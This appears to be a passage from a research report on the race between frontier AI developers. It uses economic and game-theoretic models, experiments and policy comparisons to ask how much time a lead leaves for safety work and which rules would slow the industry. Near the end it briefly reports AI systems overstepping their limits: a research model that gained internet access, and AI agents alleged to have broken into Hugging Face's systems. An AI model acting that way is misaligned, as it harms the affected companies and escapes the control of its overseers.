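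If AI systems come to do AI research themselves, imitation may weaken just as a lead becomes more valuable. Researchers who change jobs can't take a team of AI systems with them, and rivals can't distill a model that its owner never sells. In the step-by-step model, slower imitation makes neck-and-neck races much rarer.

The evidence up to December 2026 fits a lasting close race better, because the top firms are still level after a year of faster progress. But a year is short, and the most relevant evidence is secret. These would be signs that the race is staying close:

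- The lag in months between the top firms stays about the same, even if the difference in scores grows.
- OpenAI and Google report about as much acceleration as Anthropic.
- Open-weight models keep matching closed ones within months, including on private tests.

And these would be signs that a lead is compounding:

- One firm's lead in months grows over three or four releases in a row, on tests that developers can't train for.
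- That firm's progress speeds up relative to its spending on computing, while its rivals' doesn't.
- One firm's agents start to show good research judgment before its rivals' agents do, for instance by designing evaluations that METR's staff find useful.
- A firm stops selling its best model and uses the computing power for its own research. It would be giving up revenue to do so, which would suggest that it expects more from a longer lead than from its customers.

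## How much time for safety work a lead provides

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and slows to half its follower's speed to work on safety. Its lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower catches up after six months. By then the leader has made three months' progress instead of six, which delays its next advances by three months. Half of its researchers and computing power have been free for safety work during those six months.

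The same calculation works for other speeds. If 1 is the normal speed and the lead is in months of progress at that speed, then:

months until the follower catches up = lead / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

delay gained = months until the follower catches up × (1 − leader's speed)

If copying lets the follower run at 1.5 times normal speed while the leader runs at half speed, the follower catches up after three months, and the leader has gained only a month and a half for safety work. The table shows how much time a three-month lead provides in a few other cases.

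| Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Months until the follower catches up | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A leader that stops completely gains exactly its lead time for safety work, and that time is shorter the faster the follower moves. Slowing down gradually gains the same amount if the follower moves at normal speed, and is the better choice if the follower is slower. If the follower is faster, the leader does better to stop at once, because its lead is shrinking anyway and every month of half-speed work wastes some of it.

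These figures can overstate the time available. A leader that wants to stay a month ahead can use only two of its three months, and one that has overestimated its lead has even less time. For example, if the follower has an unreleased model that is only one month behind, it will catch the half-speed leader after two months instead of six. But a leader that stops selling access to its best model while it works on safety may slow the copying. Safety research that a separate team does alongside development uses up the lead only if it takes staff or computing power from development.

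In late 2026 the top firms were within weeks of each other, so the leader had only weeks for safety work before its closest rival would catch up, and about three months before the best open-weight developers would.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

The arithmetic shows what a leader could do, but it assumes the follower does no safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which every team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

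Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower holds back as long as:

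(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1.

Suppose it takes six months of work to make a system completely safe. A three-month lead is then a Δ of 0.5. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can do all six months of safety work with the same three-month lead. A follower that also did all six months would finish second. It could win by releasing a system that was half as safe, but at this level of enmity it would gain nothing.

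#### Enmity as a matter of profit

For a firm that cares only about profit, and would earn nothing after a disaster, enmity follows from what second place pays:

enmity = 1 − (profit if the rival wins / profit if the firm wins)

In Case A of the earlier payoff table, the follower earns 65 if it wins and 10 if it loses, so its enmity is 0.85. In Case B it earns 60 or nothing, so its enmity is 1. A leader with a three-month lead and six months of safety work to do would have a safety level of 0.59 in Case A and 0.5 in Case B. If second place paid half as much as first, the leader could be completely safe. A profitable second place therefore lets a leader be more careful with a given lead, and in Vickers's auctions it also helps to keep the lead changing hands.

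Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study what would happen if all the firms promised to donate part of any enormous profits. A losing firm would mind less about losing, because the winner would keep less and some of the money would go to causes the loser also values. If enmity is 0.9, the winner donates half its prize, and each firm considers a donation half as bad as a disaster, their formula gives an effective enmity of 0.6. A leader three months ahead, with six months of safety work to do, would then raise its safety level from 0.56 to 0.83.

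### What the firms know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races that differ in how much the teams know about everyone's capabilities. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of disaster in a race between two teams. "Highest possible capability" is on the same scale as safety, so when it is low, a team can improve its position a lot by reducing safety.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
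|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, highest possible capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, highest possible capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When they know every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, because a leader who is barely ahead has almost no room for safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take risks in case their rival is slightly stronger.

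These results depend on the team with the higher score winning for certain, even if it is only slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made winning a matter of chance. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is:

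e^(m × own k) / (e^(m × own k) + e^(m × rival's k))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. If m is very large, the leading state wins almost every time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety gains a competitor more. They also found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are nearly level and cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so in other races openness makes disaster less likely.

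They expect a race to be decisive when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for something that works. AI releases look like further versions of existing technology, which would make secrecy safer. But no single release has settled the AI race, so a small lead probably raises a firm's chance of eventually winning much less than it would in a decisive race.

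Uncertainty about rivals' progress can also make a leader hurry when it has time to spare. The builders of the first atomic bomb worried that they might be behind Germany, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. An AI leader that overestimates its followers may likewise use less of its lead for safety work than it could.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. A careful AI leader gives little protection if the follower releases a model a few months later that can do as much harm and is less safe.

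### When a follower gambles

In the work discussed so far, a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a gap can make the race more dangerous because the follower takes the risk.

In this model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period a state can wait, try to use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or try a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely. As in the other models, losing to a rival is bad, but a disaster is worse.

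If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits. The race then becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it tries to win with a technology it doesn't understand, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger then falls if the follower catches up. A leader facing a bitter and capable rival therefore can't assume that its lead gives it time for safety work.

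Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the overall chance of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. The weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster when a state uses it. If the powerful version has a 21% chance, the leading and trailing states both wait, and use the weaker version only if they draw level. The chance of disaster over the whole race is then about 4%. If researchers reduce the 21% to 16%, both states immediately use the most powerful version they have, and the chance of disaster over the race rises to about 17%.

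The effect reverses once the technology is safe enough, because both states then use the powerful version and further safety improvements reduce the danger. A few months of safety work by an AI leader could therefore do harm if it makes a dangerous model just safe enough to release. Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous outcome their model allows, so the outcome between real rivals could be more dangerous.

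### A race in which both firms can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about their profits would choose to slow down. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the total progress it has made. At each moment it earns:

profit = exp(αA_own − βA_rival)

where exp is the exponential function and α is greater than β.

α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Suppose capability is in years of full-speed work, α is 1 and β is 0.5. These are invented values. If one firm races for a year while the other pauses, the first firm's profit grows to 2.7 times what it was and the other's falls by 39%. If both race, both firms' profits grow by 65%, because better AI brings in new business. So β reflects business stealing, and α − β is the growth that the two firms get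 by advancing together.

Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms can go. It sets a threshold, the highest capability that anyone knows how to make safe. Only while the leading firm is above this threshold is there a danger of disaster, which could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever.

#### Racing and pacing

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold, safety research moves at half their top speed (g = 0.5), and the danger is the same however far above the threshold they go. They could both keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or both race. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold.

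| Hazard per year | Chance of a disaster within a year | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Below 22% | The firms race |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 22% to 39% | The firms race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.5 | Above 39% | The firms can pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the 0.25 a year that racing together instead of pacing adds to each firm's growth rate. The hazard reduces expected profits at its own rate, so racing is worth the danger to both firms if the hazard is below 0.25. A firm that breaks away from pacing can't do much better than it would if both raced, because its rival sees this and races too.

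The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the speed of safety research gives up growth of 0.5 a year and loses its lead. It is better off slowing down only if the hazard is above 0.5. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would earn more if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

In this example, firms that care only about profit will race even if it means a one-in-five chance of disaster each year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about other people's losses. Patience and faster safety research also make firms more willing to pace. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing would bring less extra growth.

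#### What business stealing does to restraint

More business stealing can make restraint easier or harder, depending on what happens to α. Suppose a better AI model is as valuable to its developer as before, but more of its sales come from the rival and fewer from new customers. Then α stays at 1 and β rises, say to 0.8. Because the firms now gain little by racing together, the lower cutoff falls from 0.25 to 0.1, and they can agree to slow down at a much smaller risk of disaster.

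Suppose instead that the new business stays the same and the business stealing is added to it, so α rises to 1.3 and β to 0.8. The lower cutoff doesn't change, but the upper one rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The firms can now stay stuck in a race at levels of risk that would previously have made a leader slow down by itself.

Judging whether the developers could agree to slow down therefore requires estimating both how many customers a new model takes from rivals and how much the whole market grows when all the developers improve their models. Market growth from these improvements is hard to measure while demand for AI is rising so fast.

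#### The leader that stops

In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it catch up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its follower and three months of full-speed work above the safety threshold. With safety research at half speed, the threshold will take six months to reach the leader's capability. If the leader stops now, the follower catches up after three months, and then both firms have to wait another three months.

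The lead makes the first half of the pause possible, and the follower's cooperation makes the rest possible. The leader stops only because it expects that cooperation. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is between the two cutoffs and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. If its rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 by racing immediately. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race immediately.

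If safety research is too far behind, the leader races even when the follower would cooperate, because the wait would be too long and both firms would be in danger throughout it. The leader may also race briefly before stopping.

Safety research advances at the same rate in this model whatever the firms do. A real developer that stopped could move its researchers to safety work and shorten the wait, so the model probably understates how much safety work a lead allows.

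#### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between finishing a model and releasing it. During the delay, the new capability earns no profit and creates no danger, and the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race in secret for the length of the delay and build up a lead before its rival responds.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it up to a maximum delay, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it with any delay. With α at 1, β at 0.5, g at 0.5 and a dollar next year worth about 37 cents today, the maximum delay is 3.5 months at a hazard of 0.3 and 7.7 months at 0.35. Raising α to 1.3 and β to 0.8 reduces the maximum at a hazard of 0.3 to about two months.

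For comparison, the earlier estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model was a delay of 114 days, or nearly four months. The example is too artificial to show whether that is too long. But it suggests that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could enable firms to keep an agreement they would otherwise break. The assumption that unreleased models create no danger is doubtful, since a developer's own staff and systems use them.

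Emery-Xu and colleagues study how rivals respond when they learn how far apart they are. Openness can then set off a sprint between firms that discover they are level. This conclusion concerns a different case, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms already know they are level and want to be sure they stay level.

### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being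 the last.

Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

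Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who had been more willing to gamble in an earlier task were no more likely to choose it. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high.

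The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. A player who would choose unsafe development half the time when level would do so 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This applied only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without an adjustment for the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often.

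The rules also gave trailing players a good reason to be unsafe, because only a winner could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could collect the extra points at no risk, whereas an AI disaster of the kind in the theoretical models would hurt the follower too. The finding about copying is more useful, because it suggests that firms copy each other's carelessness even when it could hurt them badly.

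#### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had shares of 22% and 33%.

Being behind had no consistent effect on safety choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it to act as a company that liked risk, it chose unsafe development 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because players who are often unsafe move faster and so tend to lead. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real AI firms whether a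 lead makes them more careful.

It isn't clear that the AI models understood what they were doing. In a separate test, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the personality in the instructions from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are very weak evidence of how an AI company would use a lead.

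### What developers have promised and done

AI developers' own safety rules partly depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed a limited form of the copying in the experiment: the company could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

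Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 made a commitment to delay development depend partly on whether the company had a significant lead. The condition makes sense because a firm without a lead has no spare time for safety work. It also means that the commitment has little force in a race as close as the one in late 2026.

Developers have since shown some interest in slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace the development of frontier AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. But a firm gives up nothing by voicing support, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

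OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else to do so. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

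If rivals kept working at their normal speed, the September pause set OpenAI back by at most 11 days. The August pause set it back by less than 14 days, because other work continued. Together, these delays add up to less than a month, and Epoch AI's index could miss a lead of a month. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on that index in late November. So a firm in a close race can stop for a week or two after a serious incident without visibly falling behind. These pauses don't show whether a firm would stop for months, as the theoretical models consider.

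## How the prize sets the industry's pace, and which policies change it

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast everyone is moving. A leader that fears being overtaken may hurry as much as two evenly matched firms, so a close race isn't always faster than one dominated by a leader. The pace depends on how much each firm gains by arriving a little earlier and how much of the added danger from hurrying it bears itself.

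In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works this out for an illustrative scenario. Three equal firms are in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm uses a fixed 5% of its computing for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Its computing doubles every six months whatever it chooses.

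A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three firms. If there is no catastrophe, one firm wins a commercial prize, and a firm that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. Delay gives safety research more time, and an extra year cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But a firm that delays also spends more months with each dangerous model.

### Why a firm won't wait another month

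Waiting a month lowers a firm's expected payoff by 2.75%. Gan attributes 0.25% to the money arriving later and the other 2.5% to a lower chance of winning the prize.

The firm pays this cost in full, but the danger falls by only a third as much as it would if all three firms waited. So the firm waits only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. In general:

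hazard reduction needed = N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

Here N is the number of firms and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how much a month's head start improves a firm's odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to earn. In the main scenario, N is 3, r is 0.25%, k is 7.5% and w is 0.5.

At the speed these firms choose, another month's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, but each firm would refuse it. If a common rule made all three wait, none would fall behind the others, so they would accept a month's delay even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25%.

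The table separates the two forces that make firms move faster in a race than they would under a common rule. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is the shared hazard, meaning each firm ignores the danger it creates for its rivals.

| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
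| Contest and shared hazard (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the shared hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. They differ so much because the shared hazard triples every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest.

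The firms in Gan's model start level, but the same formula can be applied when one is ahead. A firm a year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. The leader's incentive from the prize to finish another month sooner would be about 16% weaker than if all three were level, and each follower's about 6% weaker. That would slow the firms somewhat, but far less than a common rule would, so a race dominated by a leader can still be fast.

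### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months, the 75% and the three firms are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the contest sensitivity that would make three racing firms spend 50% of their computing on capability research, and that 50% is itself an assumption. The calculation therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race.

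Market data suggest that a head start could matter more than it does in the model, where a year's lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data, about a year of progress multiplied a model's relative share by about 15. But OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and winning their business for a few months doesn't necessarily give a firm a lasting commercial lead.

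The assumed risk matters even more. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. Removing the contest before the shared hazard then closes 69% of the gap, and removing it afterward closes 20%. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, which makes the shared hazard the larger cause.

For some inputs, no contest sensitivity makes the firms choose 50%:

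- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Every month with a dangerous model then adds so much risk that hurrying through can be safer than slowing down a little. A firm whose rivals spend 50% would do better either to almost stop or to race as fast as it can.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Impatience and the shared hazard are then enough to push the firms past 50% without any contest.
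- A year's pause for safety research would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

The first two are serious limits. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of the takeoff period. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. When Gan keeps the contest sensitivity at its original value, a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months makes the firms race at the highest speed the model allows.

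The 69 months also depend on the firms being patient, since Gan's discount rate is only 3% a year. At 12% a year, the results in the table imply that a common rule would make the takeoff period last between 37 and 55 months. The rule also maximizes the firms' own payoffs, which exclude the public's losses in a catastrophe and what patients and other customers lose by waiting years for better AI.

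### When firms wait too long

Competition can also make firms too slow to release systems they have built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms whose new AI systems may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately, or test it first and then decide whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and then withdraws the system.

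An example with invented figures shows why firms might rush. Two firms have AI systems that are either both safe or both unsafe, with even odds, and testing will reveal which. A firm that releases before testing takes on an expected loss of $2 billion from the possible harm. If the systems are safe, the firms will later have $20 billion of profit to divide. If both test first, each expects $5 billion. But a firm that releases early alone would get $16 billion of the $20 billion, so it expects 0.5 × $16 billion − $2 billion, or $6 billion. Its rival would then expect $2 billion by waiting and $3 billion by releasing too. So both release at once and expect $3 billion each, less than if both had tested.

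Now suppose that testing reveals nothing, an early release carries an expected loss of $6 billion, and going first brings only $11 billion of the $20 billion. If one firm releases its system, the other can learn from the experience without risking a loss itself. Together they would expect to gain $4 billion, but the firm that went first would expect to lose $0.5 billion, so each waits for the other and neither releases its system.

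Choi and colleagues find that as AI systems become more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing them too early to releasing them too late. If the risk is high enough, competing firms hold back, just as they would if they cooperated. Early release is more likely when going first is a bigger advantage and when the two firms' systems are similar. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

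This result matters most for failures that a firm can reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not a model whose weights people have downloaded. Firms can also keep developing the next system while they hold back a release, so they could still be racing in Gan's sense.

### What each policy does to the payoffs

The table shows the effects of several policies in Gan's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Some of the times come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the reported research shares.

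| Policy | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Profit sharing that halves the prize's share of earnings | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two firms instead of three | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Every firm publishes every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Each firm pays for all the losses its own research risks causing the three firms | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
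| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One firm alone keeps to the common rule | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 20 months for rivals | 57% |
| Every firm spends 25% of its computing on safety, with no limit on speed | 75% | 16 months | 54% |

#### Sharing the profits

Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, a firm's promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Such a clause makes winning worth less to the firm. To halve the prize's share of earnings in Gan's model, the winner would have to give two-thirds of the prize to outside causes or divide half of it equally among the three firms.

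The windfall clause might not affect today's race. Anthropic stood to lose an estimated $3.4 billion if OpenAI released a model like Claude Opus 5 first, which is probably far too little to count as a windfall. A firm also can't donate the power that comes with leading. But the prize in Gan's model comes at the end of the takeoff period, when profits could be enormous, and firms give up little by signing while such profits are still remote.

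The effect also depends on who receives the money. Sharing it with rivals makes second place more profitable, so the race would probably be closer as well as slower. A leader would then have less time for safety work before a follower caught up. Rivals that pool their profits also have less reason to cut prices. Donating the money to outside causes avoids this problem.

#### Fewer firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

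When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether this is dangerous also depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only a few developers.

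In Gan's model, each additional firm brings its own computing, and the result is similar. Two firms devote 11% to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most they can. A single firm with no possible challengers would choose the same pace that a common rule would set.

The main objection to consolidation is that it concentrates power. One firm with the only advanced AI could charge much higher prices, as Intel did in Goettler and Gordon's simulation without AMD. Its managers would also decide who could use the technology, and a government that relied on the firm might struggle to control it. The model's single firm is slow because it correctly fears a catastrophe, but a real firm might underestimate the risk, and no competitor could offer customers a safer alternative.

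A government-sponsored developer that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But the project would add a competitor, so it would help only if it were cautious. If it succeeded, much of the power would go to the government.

#### Publishing every finding

If every firm published its discoveries immediately, no firm could get ahead. Each firm's research would advance all of them together, so in Gan's model each firm would weigh the whole danger against its own gain, as it would under a common rule. Firms would slow down because they would gain so little from their own discoveries.

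Real publication falls well short of this. Firms release findings late and keep some private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. Copying that is only somewhat faster than today's might not slow the industry. In the step-by-step model described earlier, with a moderate reward for leading, the best technology advances by about 0.39 steps per period whether the imitation rate is 0.1 or 0.5. At an imitation rate of 5, where a follower copies the leader in about a fifth of a period, progress falls to about 0.10 steps per period.

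Publishing a dangerous capability could also help people who want to misuse it. Firms could avoid much of that risk by publishing only their safety findings, but each firm's capability research would stay private and the contest would continue.

#### Liability

Making firms pay for harm gives them a reason to be careful, but the right amount isn't always the full cost. Choi and colleagues show that a firm with no competitors releases its system at the best time for society if:

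(total harm − firm's liability) / firm's liability = customers' benefit / firm's profit

For example, a safe system might be worth $3 billion to customers and $1 billion to the firm, while an unsafe one would do $40 billion of harm. Because the firm collects only a quarter of the benefit, the right liability is a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion. If the firm had to pay the full $40 billion, it would be too cautious.

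With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm can still gain by releasing first. Gan's results also show that liability would solve only part of the problem. When each firm takes into account all the losses its research might cause across the three firms, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

Greater legal liability doesn't deter a firm from risking a disaster that would destroy it, because the firm couldn't pay the larger bill. Governments could instead charge firms for the risk in advance, through a fee or compulsory insurance, though someone would have to estimate that risk. Ordinary lawsuits could still discourage the careless habits behind smaller accidents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its AI agents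 breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

#### A common limit on speed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk from each American AI company and that the government cap that risk. It judged that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe in its scenario from 75% to 40%. In September, Amodei called for pacing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and also offered a three-part plan for industry regulation, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

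A rule that binds every firm reduces risk much more than a promise by one firm. In Gan's model, a single firm that slows to the common pace achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals still spend 35% of their computing on capability research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such promises because, in their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they speed up if it is small enough.

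The common rule also gives each firm a strong reason to cheat. At the slow pace, another month's delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.25% a firm acting alone would demand in return for waiting. Enforcement therefore needs inspections and penalties. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring with banking supervision, because bank regulators can impose serious penalties.

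Foreign competition is an even harder problem. The common rule would lengthen the takeoff period by 51 months, while Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in December 2026. American firms could therefore lose their lead within months if an American rule nearly stopped research. Supporters can reply that followers would slow down too, because they partly depend on copying the leaders, but nobody knows by how much. A rule that limited the delay to a year would be easier to defend and would still lower the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model to 47%.

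#### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics see the proposals as a way for the leading firms to keep out competitors. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and Karpf points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares AI to the airlines, whose regulator approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers have already complained about being left out, because the government discussed a voluntary framework with the largest companies but did not publish it.

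Whether a rule protects the leader depends on what it limits. A rule that halves every firm's speed preserves the lead, since a follower that was three months behind now needs six months to reach the leader's present capability. A cap on how capable a model can be until safety research catches up erodes the lead, because the leader has to wait while followers draw level, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the cost of complying with either rule could keep out small firms.

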